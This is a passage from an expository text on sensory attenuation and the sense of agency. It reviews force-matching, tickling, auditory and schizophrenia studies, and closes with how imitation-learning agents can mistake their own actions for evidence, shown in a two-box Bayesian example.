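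Shergill, Bays and colleagues, in *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003), measured the effect by having pairs of people take turns pressing on each other's left index finger. They told each person to repeat the force they had just felt, and neither person knew the other's instructions. A motor started the exchange with a push of 0.25 newtons, about the weight of 25 grams. On average each press was 38 percent harder than the one before, and over eight turns the force grew by 3.2 newtons.

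The researchers then tested 12 people individually. A motor pressed on the left index finger, and the person reproduced that force on the same finger. When people pushed with their other index finger, they pressed too hard. When they used a joystick to control the motor, they came much closer to the right force. On a graph of reproduced force against original force, the line for finger presses started 0.53 newtons higher than the joystick line and rose 49 percent more steeply. If the joystick matches had been perfect, a person copying 1 newton with a finger would have pressed with about 2 newtons.

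Subtracting a fixed amount from self-produced touch would cause different errors than scaling it down. Suppose a person using the joystick reproduces forces of 1 and 3 newtons correctly. If the brain subtracts 0.6 newtons, the person has to press with 1.6 and 3.6 newtons to get the same sensations. If it divides by 1.6, they have to press with 1.6 and 4.8 newtons.

Two earlier studies favoured subtraction because people reproducing a force exceeded it by a mostly constant amount. In *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability*, Valè, Tomić and colleagues (2025) point out that memory could produce much of this pattern. People remember a force as closer to the average of the forces they have recently felt, so they reproduce weak forces too strongly and strong ones too weakly. Because this also happens with a joystick or slider, Valè and colleagues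 compared finger presses with joystick or slider matches to the same original force, which removes the memory error from the comparison.

Scaling fitted better than fixed subtraction in every group of healthy participants. In a data set from 121 people, the average scaling factor was 1.61, so a self-produced force felt 38 percent weaker (1 − 1/1.61). In another data set, the factor rose from 1.45 in young adults to 1.97 in older ones.

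The model also explains why finger presses vary more from trial to trial than slider matches do. The factor depends on a noisy prediction of the touch, so the factor itself varies, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 in the data set from 121 people. Suppose slider matches average 2 newtons with a standard deviation of 0.3. Multiplying them by exactly 1.61 would give finger presses with a standard deviation of 0.48. Letting the factor vary raises this to 0.57. Valè and colleagues found extra variation even after allowing for stronger presses varying more, although the evidence was inconclusive in one small group. They also found that the presses had a long tail towards high forces. Multiplying two varying quantities produces such a tail, but their subtraction model does not.

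These results rule out subtracting the same amount from every touch. They also rule out the complete cancellation seen in some animal neurons, since people can still feel their own touch. But they are consistent with subtracting a fixed share of the predicted force. If the prediction is right on average, removing 38 percent of it leaves 62 percent of the sensation, just as dividing by 1.61 does.

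### Is the prediction necessary?

The brain might dull touch whenever a finger presses hard, without predicting anything. Sensitivity does fall in a moving limb, but in the force-matching task the finger that feels the force is at rest. To explain the results, the dulling would have to spread from the other hand and be weaker with a joystick, perhaps because moving a joystick takes less force.

Valè and colleagues tested whether pressing itself dulls touch, using older data from 16 people. Equipment between the two fingers halved the force of the active finger, passed it on unchanged or doubled it. To produce the same force on the resting finger, participants had to press four times as hard when the force was halved as when it was doubled. If pressing dulled touch, the attenuation should have been much stronger when they pressed harder, but the estimated factors were nearly the same, at 1.18,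 1.20 and 1.19. This experiment had no joystick condition, so the researchers took those values from the data set of 121 people. That makes the absolute size of the factors uncertain, but it affects the comparison between the three conditions less because all three used the same values.

Other experiments suggest the same. A tap feels weaker when people expect their fingers to make contact, even when the moving finger unexpectedly meets nothing. It doesn't feel weaker if they make the same movement without expecting contact, or if a machine taps both fingers at once.

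### Self-tickling and delayed touch

Prediction may also explain why people cannot tickle themselves. In a 1971 test, adults found strokes on the soles of their feet more ticklish when someone else applied them. *The extraordinary enigma of ordinary tickle behavior* (2025) reports that about 98 percent of people feel their own touches as weaker or less ticklish than external touches.

In *Spatio-temporal prediction modulates the perception of self-produced stimuli*, Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert (1999) had participants move one robot with the left hand while a second robot reproduced the movement as a stroke on the right palm. Participants rated this stroke as less tickly, less intense and less pleasant than one that a robot produced by itself. As the researchers increased the delay between the movement and the stroke from 0 to 200 milliseconds, tickliness ratings rose steadily, although the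 movement and the stroke were otherwise the same. The prediction must therefore specify when the touch will arrive.

Kilteni, Houborg and Ehrsson (2019), in *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch*, tested whether people can learn a new delay between a movement and the touch it causes. Thirty participants tapped a sensor with the right index finger, and a motor delivered a tap of 2 newtons to the left index finger. The participants then compared the strength of that tap with that of a later one. After 500 practice taps without an added delay, an immediate tap felt 0.08 to 0.20 newtons weaker (95 percent confidence interval) than a tap the person had not made. A tap that came 100 milliseconds late did not feel detectably weaker.

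After 500 practice taps with the 100-millisecond delay, immediate taps were attenuated less than before and delayed taps more. Participants who showed a larger change for one also tended to show a larger change for the other, as expected if the predicted time had simply moved. In a follow-up with new participants, 50 practice taps were enough to increase the attenuation of delayed taps, while the decrease for immediate taps was clear after 200.

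The effect on tickling was smaller. Another 30 people used a pair of robots to stroke their own forearms. They compared an immediate stroke with one delayed by 150 milliseconds and chose the more ticklish. They chose the delayed stroke 73 percent of the time after practising without a delay and 65 percent after practising with one, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

Predicting one's own touch may not fully explain why people are less ticklish when they tickle themselves. *The human tickle response and mechanisms of self-tickle suppression* (2022) reports that when people tickled themselves while someone else was tickling them, they rated ticklishness lower and laughed later. Subtracting only the touch they produced themselves should have left the other person's touch as ticklish as before. Touching oneself therefore seems to dampen ticklishness more broadly as well.

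### Treating attenuation as a judgement of cause

The joystick result is hard to explain if the brain weakens whatever it can predict. A person holding the joystick controls the force and could learn to predict it, but feels it at close to full strength. Valè and colleagues suggest that the link between moving a joystick and feeling a push on another finger is too unfamiliar for the brain to treat the push as self-produced. They also note that people can predict many external events, such as the bang of a door they watch someone push shut. If the brain weakens some sensations so that external events stand out, it needs some way to judge what caused a sensation as well as predict it.

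Eckert, Fuehrer and colleagues (2025) build that judgement into their model in *Modelling sensory attenuation as Bayesian causal inference across two datasets*. Their first data set came from 32 people who stroked a finger across a ridged object at about 20 centimetres per second. At that speed, the ridges made the finger vibrate at either 40 or 240 cycles per second. Before the finger reached the ridges, a device on it delivered a brief vibration at one of those two frequencies, and participants said whether they had felt it. They missed it more often when its frequency matched the one the ridges were about to produce.

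The model compares three possible causes at each moment. If the person's own movement is the cause, the frequency should be close to the one the ridges will produce. If an external event is the cause, all frequencies are equally likely. If there is no vibration, the frequency should be near zero. The simulated person reports a vibration only when an external cause is the most probable. Attenuation here is an error of attribution, because when the device produces a vibration that matches the ridges, the model attributes it to the person's own movement and misses it.

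The causal model fit people's responses to mismatched vibrations well, but when the frequencies matched, it predicted significantly fewer detections than people made. On average, each participant's data were about three times as probable under the causal model as under a simpler model that gave each person a fixed tendency to answer yes. This advantage is modest for one person but very large when multiplied across all 32 participants.

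In the second data set, 23 people held a lever and watched a video of a hand making the same movement, with a delay of up to 417 milliseconds. They noticed delays less readily when they moved the lever themselves than when a machine moved it. The model infers whether what the person sees and what they feel have one cause or two, and reports a delay if two causes are more probable. It matched the participants' responses better than models that always assume one cause or always assume two.

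This is weaker evidence about how people recognise their own actions. When a machine moves someone's hand, the sight and the feeling of the movement still have a common cause, so inferring a common cause does not establish who moved the hand. Eckert and colleagues also fitted the model separately to active and passive movement, so it reproduced the difference between them but did not predict it from the fact that the person was moving. Neither analysis compared causal inference with subtraction or scaling.

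### Do sounds drift towards the average?

Johnen and Zimmermann (2025), in *Regression to the mean explains perception of action consequences*, argue that attenuation may need no special mechanism for self-produced input. Studies of sound had produced contradictory results, with some finding that self-produced tones seem quieter and others that they seem louder. The studies that found attenuation had mostly used loud tones. Johnen and Zimmermann proposed that perception pulls a predictable tone towards the average loudness a person is used to:

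perceived loudness = w × actual loudness + (1 − w) × average loudness.

With an average of 60 decibels and w at 0.9, an 80-decibel tone sounds like 78 and a 40-decibel tone sounds like 42.

The study tested 330 people in three experiments. In the first, participants compared the loudness of two tones. One group triggered the first tone by pressing a key, while the other heard it at an unpredictable moment. Both groups overestimated quiet tones and underestimated the loudest ones, but this bias towards the average was about twice as strong in the group that pressed the key.

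In the second experiment, participants did nothing to produce the tone, but a visual cue showed when it would come. For one group, two bars moved towards each other and the tone sounded as they met. For another, a flash came shortly before the tone. The pull towards the average was about as strong as it had been with key presses, and the data favoured no difference over some difference by a ratio of between three and just over four to one. The pull therefore seemed to depend more on knowing when the tone would come than on causing it.

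The third experiment changed the average loudness by making the tones that participants triggered loud on 80 percent of trials, or quiet on 80 percent. When most tones were loud, the rare quiet ones sounded about 4 decibels louder than they were. When most were quiet, the rare loud ones sounded quieter than they had before. The much larger effect on quiet tones suggests that something else, perhaps extra attention to them, also contributed.

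The accounts make different predictions about weak stimuli and about predictable stimuli that the person did not cause:

| Account | A weak stimulus the person produces | A strong stimulus the person produces | A predictable stimulus from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract a fixed amount | Feels weaker by that amount | Feels weaker by the same amount | No change |
| Scale by a noisy prediction | Feels weaker by a fixed share | Feels weaker by the same share, and varies more | No change |
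| Infer the cause | Feels weaker if it seems self-produced | Feels weaker if it seems self-produced | Feels weaker if mistaken for a self-produced one |
| Regression to the mean | Feels stronger | Feels weaker | Same as a self-produced one |

Force matching counts against regression to the mean as the explanation for self-touch. In the data set of 121 people, participants pressed too hard at every force. Regression should have made weak self-produced forces feel stronger, so participants should have pressed more lightly when matching them. Regression could still explain the result if the relevant average came from everyday life and was lower than all the forces in the experiment. But it would also have to explain why people matched forces so much better with the slider, since they controlled the timing in that condition too. Johnen and Zimmermann caution that touching oneself and pressing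 a key for a tone may differ, because a key press has no natural connection to a tone.

Even for sound, predictable timing may not be the whole explanation. In *Behavioural and electrophysiological correlates of sensory attenuation*, Giannini, Nierhaus and colleagues (2025) had 28 people either reach for a ball in virtual reality or keep still while it came to them. Contact could set off a click or an electrical pulse to the fingertip. Participants could see the contact coming in both conditions, but they judged the click weaker when they had reached for the ball. There was no such difference for the pulse.

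The click result is hard to explain by regression unless moving the hand made the timing more predictable than watching the ball did. The result could also reflect a general loss of sensitivity during movement. Giannini and colleagues used only one intensity of self-produced click for each person, well above the quietest that person could hear, so their experiment cannot show whether quiet clicks would have seemed louder. The lack of an effect for the electric pulse is less surprising, because touching a ball doesn't normally cause a shock.

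For self-touch, the data favour scaling over a fixed subtraction, and the gain and delay experiments link the scaling to a specific prediction. Causal inference could be part of the same process, determining whether the brain scales a sensation down at all. When a touch has an unexpected strength, the scaling model applies the same average factor however far the touch departs from the prediction, whereas with causal inference the attenuation should fade as the mismatch grows. In the older experiment, the relation between the two fingers stayed the same for a whole block of trials, which gave participants time to learn it. Changing it unpredictably from trial to trial would give a clearer test.

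### Which errors to learn from

The agent in the room must also decide whether the extra degree should change its forward model. If the heater has become stronger, the model ought to predict a larger rise next time. If the sun came out, the same correction would make the next prediction worse. An echo canceller handles this by pausing its learning when it detects a second voice. An agent that has inferred the probable cause can instead reduce the correction in proportion:

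new prediction = old prediction + m × p × error,

where m is the usual learning rate and p is the probability that the error came from the agent's own side. With m at 0.5, the agent with the precise prediction has a p of 0.24 and raises its prediction for the heater from 2 to 2.12. The agent with the imprecise prediction has a p of 0.59 and raises it to 2.29.

In *Sensorimotor Recalibration Depends on Attribution of Sensory Prediction Errors to Internal Causes*, Wilke, Synofzik and Lindner (2013) looked for this kind of learning in people. Eleven participants pointed in directions they chose, without seeing their hand. A white disc showed where the fingertip was, but on most of these trials the computer rotated the disc's path by 5, 10, 20 or 40 degrees to one side. The participants knew this could happen. After each movement, they marked the direction they thought they had pointed in.

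If the disc was 10 degrees off and a person's estimate was also 10 degrees off, they had attributed the whole error to themselves. If the estimate matched the true movement, they had attributed all of it to the computer. A trial without the disc followed each of these trials, and the participant pointed and estimated the direction again. Any remaining shift in the estimate showed how far the earlier error had changed their internal prediction. The table gives both measures as shares of the rotation and in degrees.

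| Rotation | Share taken as one's own | In degrees | Share carried into the next trial | In degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.54 | 2.7 | No reliable shift | – |
| 10° | 0.57 | 5.7 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 20° | 0.38 | 7.6 | 0.14 | 2.8 |
| 40° | 0.19 | 7.6 | 0.07 | 2.8 |

Doubling the rotation from 20 to 40 degrees doubled the error, but participants learned the same amount and attributed the same amount of the error to themselves. A limit on learning from large errors could explain the unchanged learning without any role for attribution, so Wilke and colleagues compared trials with the same rotation. At 10, 20 and 40 degrees, participants tended to learn more after trials on which they had attributed more of the error to themselves. They also changed their next movement in the direction that would compensate for the shift.

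On individual trials, participants usually split the error between themselves and the computer, like the agent that divides the extra degree between the heater and the sun. All-or-nothing judgements would have produced two separate clusters of estimates. However, the experiment measured attribution only indirectly. A person could produce similar estimates without thinking about causes, by averaging the seen position of the disc with the felt position of the hand and giving vision less weight when the two were far apart.

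The computer caused all these errors, yet one trial was enough to shift people's predictions. These shifts do little harm if external disturbances vary, because the corrections tend to cancel over time. But people learn to predict a constant disturbance, even when it first seems external. Kilteni and colleagues note that people tend to attribute a touch delayed by 100 milliseconds to an outside cause, but their participants came to predict it after repeated exposure. *Effect before Cause* (2009) concludes that people adjust the expected timing of an action's effects only when they can be confident that their own command produced the sensation. Kilteni's participants may have had enough reason to treat the delayed taps as their own, because the taps followed every movement.

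An agent can also preserve a mistake if it lets attribution control how much it learns. Suppose the heater permanently starts adding 3 degrees, and the sun stops shining. The agent with the precise prediction sees a rise of 3 and gives sunshine a probability of 0.76. If it uses 0.76 as the prior for the next step, another rise of 3 brings the probability to 0.96. The more certain it becomes about the sun, the less it corrects its model of the heater. A step with the heater off would expose the mistake, because the reading would not rise.

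## When people misjudge what they caused

An agent whose heater warms a room by one degree may attribute the change to the sun, and it can keep making that mistake for a long time. Some people similarly attribute their own movements or thoughts to someone else, while others think they caused events that they didn't. Psychologists use both kinds of mistake to study the sense of agency, the feeling of causing something through one's own action.

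### Hearing one's own thoughts as a voice

A person with schizophrenia may pick up a comb and feel that an outside force moved their hand, which is called a delusion of control. Many people with the illness also hear voices when nobody is speaking. In 1978 the psychiatrist Irwin Feinberg suggested that faulty corollary discharge might explain some of these symptoms, and the psychologist Christopher Frith developed the idea. On Frith's account, if the brain's prediction of a movement is missing or wrong, the person's own movement surprises them and seems to have an outside cause. The account can also explain the voices if inner speech, or silently talking to oneself, is an action with its own corollary discharge.

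This account implies that patients should be better than other people at force matching, in which healthy people press too hard because their own touch feels weak. Researchers found this advantage when they tested 19 patients and 19 healthy volunteers. To copy a force of 2 newtons with a finger, the average healthy volunteer would have pressed with about 3.5 newtons and the average patient with about 2.8. With a joystick, the two groups did about equally well. Inattention or clumsiness would have made the patients less accurate, so they probably felt their own touch more strongly than the volunteers did. But they still pressed too hard, which means they had lost only part of the usual attenuation.

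People may misjudge what they caused even when the brain's prediction is correct. *Schizophrenia and disordered sensorimotor control* (2026) describes a model in which the brain gives too much weight to sensory input, so the prediction has less effect on what the person feels.

### Brain responses to self-made sounds

Electrodes on the scalp record a negative wave, called the N1, about a tenth of a second after a sound begins. Loud sounds produce a larger N1 than quiet ones. The wave is usually smaller when people hear themselves speak than when they listen to a recording of the same speech. Many studies have found that this suppression is weaker in people with schizophrenia.

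Liermann-Koch, Thielen and colleagues (2025), in *Corollary discharge and efference copy mechanisms in schizophrenia and controls*, compared tones that people triggered by pressing a button with the same sequence of tones played back to them. At one central electrode, pressing the button reduced the N1, an early brain response to sound, by 48 percent in 30 healthy people and by 19 percent in 27 patients. The patients still clearly showed some suppression, so their brains must have had some information about the coming tone.

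That information may arrive late. *Electrophysiological and diffusion tensor imaging evidence of delayed corollary discharges* (2011) reports a similar experiment with 21 patients and 25 healthy people, in which the tone came 0, 50 or 100 milliseconds after the button press. The patients showed too little suppression when the tone was immediate. This deficit disappeared with a 50-millisecond delay and returned at 100 milliseconds, as we would expect if the patients' prediction reached the auditory cortex about 50 milliseconds late. The delay helped most in patients whose scans showed particular properties in the nerve fibres between the areas that send and receive the signal. Only 15 patients had these scans, and a correlation cannot show that damaged fibres caused the lag.

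If weak suppression causes people to hear voices, suppression should be weakest in those with the worst hallucinations, but several studies found no such relation. Sonnelid, Boden and colleagues (2026), in *Corollary discharge dysfunction in auditory verbal hallucinations*, suggest that those studies used rating scales that were too broad. Their own study used a scale designed for hallucinations and had 14 people with persistent voices and 15 healthy people say "ah" and then listen to the recording. Patients with more severe hallucinations showed less suppression (r = −0.54). With only 14 patients, however, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.83 to −0.01, so the true relation could be strong or almost absent. The average difference between the two groups was moderate (0.64 standard deviations) but not statistically significant.

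### A syllable that nobody speaks aloud

These experiments used audible sounds, whereas the theory of voices concerns silent speech. In *Corollary Discharge Dysfunction to Inner Speech*, Whitford, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested inner speech by controlling its timing. Participants watched a line move across a screen. When it reached a mark, they imagined saying "ba" or "bi" and, at the same moment, heard one of the two syllables through headphones. In some blocks they only listened. If inner speech produces a specific prediction, imagining "ba" should reduce the brain's response to hearing "ba" but not "bi".

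The study included 55 patients who were currently hearing voices, 44 patients who were not, and 43 healthy people. The table shows how the size of the N1 differed between conditions, with the effect size d for each reliable difference.

| Group | Matching syllable, compared with listening only | Mismatching syllable, compared with listening only |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | Smaller (0.38) | No reliable difference |
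| Patients hearing voices | Larger (0.41) | No reliable difference |
| Patients not hearing voices | No reliable difference | Smaller (0.43) |

In patients who heard voices, the effect was reversed, rather than absent as Whitford and colleagues had expected. Imagining a syllable changed these patients' response only when it matched the one they heard, so some signal about the content of their inner speech must have reached the auditory system. This would not have happened if they had no corollary discharge for inner speech. The researchers suggest that the signal makes the expected sound stand out instead of damping it, which could lead a person to mistake inner speech for a voice.

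Whitford and colleagues' original prediction also failed for the patients without voices, who were expected to resemble the healthy group but showed suppression for the wrong syllable. Patients who had heard voices in the past did not differ detectably from those with no recorded history of them. Across all 99 patients, more severe hallucinations went with less suppression, but the correlation was weak (−0.22). The groups also differed in diagnosis and medication, and patients hearing voices took higher doses on average. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that inner speech affects hearing abnormally in schizophrenia, and weaker evidence that this abnormality causes voices. No participant had to judge whether a syllable came from inside or outside, so the experiment did not directly measure misjudgments of source.

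A follow-up, *Exploring the Mechanisms Underlying the Phenomenon of Inner Speaking-Induced Suppression* (2026), found that a changed expectation of hearing a sound does not explain the normal suppression, but corollary discharge remains a possible explanation. *Neurophysiological evidence of motor preparation dysfunction during inner speech* (Chung, Whitford and colleagues, 2025) found abnormal brain activity as patients prepared to speak silently, so the fault may also begin before the brain forms any prediction.

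### Tables, Ouija boards and typing for someone else

Healthy people can also fail to recognize movements they cause. In the 1850s, people at séances rested their hands on a table, felt it move and sincerely denied pushing it. The physicist Michael Faraday put a stack of cards, lightly stuck together, between their hands and the table. The top cards slid furthest, which showed that the hands had moved first. If the table had moved first, it would have dragged the bottom cards ahead of the top ones. When Faraday added a pointer that let the sitters see their own sideways pressure, the table stopped moving.

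On a Ouija board, two or more people rest their fingers on a small pointer that slides from letter to letter. Sharing the pointer makes it hard to judge what moved it. Suppose two people each push hard enough to move it 2 centimetres, and it moves 4. Each correctly senses 2 centimetres of movement that they did not produce. Someone who believes in spirits can attribute that extra movement to a spirit, although it came from the other person.

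Andersen and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive Minds in Ouija Board Sessions*, recorded the eye movements of 40 people at a conference for enthusiasts. When participants spelled out words on purpose, they often looked at the next letter before the pointer reached it. They did this less often in ordinary sessions. The researchers could explain the meaningful answers in those sessions only by considering both partners together. Believers reported less control over the pointer than sceptics did. This suggests that belief affects the feeling of control, although people who feel little control may also be more likely to become believers.

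Facilitated communication had much more serious consequences. In this practice, a facilitator supports the hand or arm of a disabled person, often someone with autism who doesn't speak, while that person types. It spread in the United States in the early 1990s because it seemed to show that people could read and write when others had thought they couldn't. Some of the typed messages accused relatives of abuse.

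Wheeler and colleagues (1993), in *An Experimental Assessment of Facilitated Communication*, tested who was choosing the words when 12 people with autism typed with the support of nine facilitators. Each partner saw a picture hidden from the other, and the partner with autism then typed its name with the facilitator's support. When the pictures differed, the typing never correctly named the one the partner with autism had seen, and it often named the facilitator's. The facilitators were writing the messages without knowing it. Defenders of the method objected that testing made the typists anxious. Anxiety could explain wrong answers, but not why so many of them matched a picture that only the facilitator had seen.

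In *Clever Hands*, Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow (2003) reproduced this mistake in the laboratory. They told student volunteers that a partner would hear yes-or-no questions, and asked them to sense the partner's slight finger movements and press the corresponding key. The partner worked for the researchers and heard no questions. The volunteers still answered easy questions correctly nearly nine times out of ten, and they credited the partner with more than a third of the influence on the answers.

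Nothing suggests that these volunteers or the facilitators had faulty corollary discharge. They began with a strong but false belief about who was acting, and the small movements of their own hands were not enough to correct it.

### Claiming a movement someone else chose

Wegner and Wheatley's *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999) describes an experiment meant to produce the opposite mistake. A student and an accomplice of the researchers rested their fingers on a small board attached to a computer mouse. Together they moved a pointer in slow circles over a screen full of small objects, stopping every half minute or so. After each stop, the student rated how much they had intended it, from 0 (merely allowed it to happen) to 100 (fully intended it).

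Both wore headphones. The student heard music and occasional words, and believed that the accomplice heard something similar. The accomplice instead heard instructions, four of which were to stop the pointer on a particular object, such as a swan. The student heard the word "swan" 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it.

The 51 students gave higher ratings when the word came 1 or 5 seconds before the stop than when it came 30 seconds before or 1 second after. Their average rating for all the forced stops was 52, close to the 56 they gave to unforced stops. When the accomplice let the pointer stop freely, hearing an object's name did not bring it noticeably closer to that object, which suggests that the word did not lead the students to steer there themselves.

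Wegner and Wheatley concluded that people infer they caused an action when they think of it just beforehand, the thought fits the action, and nothing else seems an obvious cause. Their results support a modest version of this claim. The ratings were mostly near the middle of the scale, so the students were unsure. They were also helping to move the board, so they had some reason to think they had contributed to the stop.

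In 2004, Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman had participants watch themselves in a mirror while someone hidden behind them reached forward, so that the other person's arms appeared in place of their own. Participants felt more control over the arms when they heard each instruction before the arms carried it out. The increase was small, but it could not have come from comparing a motor command with its results, because the participants had sent no command to those arms.

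### What a match can and cannot establish

*What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* (2016) names Wegner's theory and the comparator model as the two most influential explanations of the sense of agency. The comparator model is the general form of Frith's account. In this model, people feel that they acted when the predicted and actual sensations match, and that something or someone else did when they don't. *The case for the comparator model* (Carruthers, 2010) defends it as an explanation of both the normal sense of agency and its breakdowns.

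Zaadnoordijk, Besold and Hunnius (2019), in *A match does not make a sense*, object that matching cannot produce the feeling by itself. A match establishes only

equal(prediction, observation).

A sense of agency needs at least

mine(a) and cause(a, e),

meaning that the action a was mine and that it caused the event e. Nothing in the first statement mentions an owner or a cause. To get from one to the other, a person or machine has to make a further inference.

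In 2016, Schillaci and colleagues built a robot that learned to predict and damp the noise of its own motors, while sounds it could not predict stood out. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues ask how the robot could know that the predictable sounds were its own. It may only be sorting signals into two groups, which the researchers then name "self" and "other". Programming those names into the robot would not give it any idea of causing a sound. It would have the beginnings of a sense of agency only if it took the further step of reasoning that its prediction matched the sound because its own action had produced the sound.

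An agent can't tell whether it caused a change just by checking whether its prediction was correct. Suppose it does nothing, predicts that the sun will raise the thermometer reading by 1 degree, and sees a rise of 1 degree. The prediction matches the reading, but the agent caused none of the rise. A mismatch doesn't show who acted either. An unpredicted hand movement might feel strange to a patient, but that feeling alone doesn't explain the belief that a particular person or force is controlling the hand.

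Zaadnoordijk and colleagues accept that the original theorists may never have meant the match to be sufficient, but they criticize research on infants and robots that treats it as sufficient. Adults may draw the further inference so readily that experimenters overlook it, but researchers cannot assume that a three-month-old can draw it. The extinction burst in the mobile experiment may indicate that an infant has drawn it. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues report the burst in infants of 3 to 4.5 months whose brain responses showed surprise when the mobile stopped responding.

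Comparison could still supply part of the evidence, even if the objection is right. *From action intentions to action effects* (2014) observes that people rarely notice a feeling of authorship until something goes wrong. A match might then produce no feeling, and people might assume they are in control until a mismatch makes them doubt it. On this account, a match doesn't have to be enough to show people that they caused something, but their assumption that they are in control must come from something other than the comparison.

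### Goals, timing and prior beliefs

Several experiments suggest that people judge their control partly by whether they succeeded. In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (2015), participants steered a moving dot towards a target with two keys. In one condition, the computer ignored their wrong key presses. Participants reported more control in this condition because they performed better, even though the dot's movements matched their commands less closely. *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* (2025) reports two experiments that separated what people wanted to happen from what they could predict, and their sense of agency depended on whether they got what they wanted.

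When researchers ask people how much control they felt, people may partly be rating how well things went. Even so, these findings are a problem for any theory that relies only on sensory prediction. *The Senses of Agency and Ownership* (2018) notes two common criticisms of the comparator model, that it neglects other cues and that people can feel agency without any sensory feedback to compare. *Sense of Agency for Movements* (Christensen and Grünbaum, 2018) goes further and rejects the model as unsatisfactory.

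Patients seem to use some of these other cues normally. In *Impaired frontal processing during agency inferences in schizophrenia*, 31 patients and 31 healthy people pressed a key to produce a particular colour, without knowing whether their key press determined the result. Both groups felt more agency when the colour matched their goal. The patients' sense of agency was not related to activity in the frontal areas involved in healthy people, so the two groups may have reached similar judgements in different ways.

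The timing of an intention may also matter. *Timing of the Sense of Volition in Patients With Schizophrenia* (2020) asked people to watch a fast clock, move whenever they liked, and report when they had decided to move and when they had moved. Healthy people reported deciding 100 milliseconds before they actually moved and moving 19 milliseconds before, a gap of 81 milliseconds. Patients reported times of 19 and 7.4 milliseconds before, a gap of about 12. On Wegner's theory, an intention must seem to come before an action to seem like its cause. However, people may work out when they decided only after they have moved, so the short gap could be a result of a weak sense of agency rather than its cause.

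People also tend to perceive a deliberate action and its effect as closer together in time than they were, which psychologists call intentional binding. *Impaired perception of temporal contiguity between action and effect* (Roth, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) found less binding in patients with delusions of control than in healthy people or patients without delusions, and binding was weaker in patients with stronger delusions. The paper's explanation is that these patients assign a low prior probability to their own actions causing what follows.

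A low prior can reverse a judgement even when the comparison works perfectly. Suppose the sensory evidence is four times as likely if a person caused an event as if something else did. Someone who starts with even odds ends with a probability of 0.8 of having caused it, while someone who starts at 0.1 reaches only 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9), or about 0.31, and attributes the event to something else. But the correlation that Roth and colleagues found does not show whether the low prior came first, because a person who has repeatedly felt controlled from outside would have reason to adopt one.

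A fault in prediction could also lead to a misleading prior. *Embodied Predictions, Agency, and Psychosis* (2020) proposes that when corollary discharge fails to suppress self-caused input, the brain may compensate by relying more on its expectations about the outside world. Both faults would then contribute to the same hallucination.

Patients may also make the opposite mistake and feel in control of events they did not cause, as Voss, Moore and colleagues (2010) note in *Altered awareness of action in schizophrenia*. An unreliable prediction could produce both mistakes, whereas a missing one should only make people disown their actions. With an unreliable prediction, a person would have to depend more on goals, timing and beliefs, which sometimes suggest that they caused an event and sometimes that they didn't.

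### Four sources of error

The force-matching and N1 results count against a completely missing signal in most patients, since both groups of patients kept some attenuation. The delay experiment supports a late signal, at least for tones, and the unusual responses to inner speech suggest that the content of the prediction can be imprecise or have the wrong effect. Facilitated communication gives the clearest evidence for a misleading prior. One person may have several of these faults, but each would show differently in behaviour:

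| Error | What goes wrong | How it would show in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Missing signal | No prediction reaches the sensory area | The person's own touch feels as strong as anyone else's at every delay, and they copy forces accurately with a finger |
| Late signal | The prediction arrives after the effect | Immediate effects seem external, but adding a short delay makes them feel self-caused |
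| Imprecise prediction | The prediction is variable or too general | Attenuation is weak or covers the wrong sensations, and the person relies on other cues and makes mistakes in both directions |
| Misleading prior | The person starts with a false belief about who is acting | Attenuation can be normal, but judgements change with what the person believes or has just been thinking about |

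## When an agent treats its own actions as evidence about the world

The facilitators who typed for someone else were wrong about who had acted. A program that learns by watching an expert can make a different mistake, called self-delusion. It guesses at a hidden fact about the world, acts on that guess, and then treats its own action as evidence that the guess was right.

The error comes from using a predictor as an agent. A sequence model learns from recordings to predict what comes next from everything so far. If the recordings show an expert at work, the model learns to predict the expert's next action, and an engineer can turn it into an agent by having it carry out whatever it predicts. This is a form of imitation learning. An expert's actions often reveal what the expert knows. A driver who slows down on an empty road has probably seen a hazard, so a good model will predict one. But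 when the model itself slows the car, it may predict a hazard that isn't there.

### Two boxes and one prize

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the error with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

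Let θ be the box with the prize, a the box that someone opens and o what they find. Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2. The expert then opens box 1. The expert would certainly do this if the prize were in box 1 and would never do it if the prize were in box 2, so Bayes' rule gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1.

The model predicts a prize with certainty, and as long as the expert is choosing, it is always right.

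Now the model has to choose. It has no information about θ, so it gives each box a probability of 1/2 and opens one at random, say box 1. If it updates its beliefs as before, it again concludes that the prize is certainly in box 1. It would have been just as certain about box 2 if it had opened that one, but it will find the frog half the time.

The correct calculation treats the action as an intervention, do(a = 1). The model's choice did not depend on where the prize was, so it had the same probability, q, in both cases:

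P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (1/2 × q) / (1/2 × q + 1/2 × q) = 1/2.

The predicted chance of a prize is then 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2, which is correct.

### The factor that drops out

The difference is easier to see once the box is open and the model has observed o. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

Conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

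Intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The factor P(a | θ) drops out. It is the probability that the expert would have taken this action if θ were true, and it represents the evidence from the choice itself. The last factor, which represents the evidence from the outcome, stays. An agent can therefore learn about the world from the effects of its actions, but not from the fact that it took them.

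If the model opens box 1 and finds the frog, the second formula correctly implies that the prize is in box 2. The first formula gives zero for both boxes, because no expert in the recordings found a frog.

Ortega and colleagues compare this with the efference copy, since in both cases the system needs to know which events it produced. The electric fish subtracts the predicted effect of its pulse and learns about its surroundings from what remains. The agent with the boxes instead keeps the effect of its action, since finding a frog is informative, and discards the evidence its choice of action would have provided if an expert had made it.

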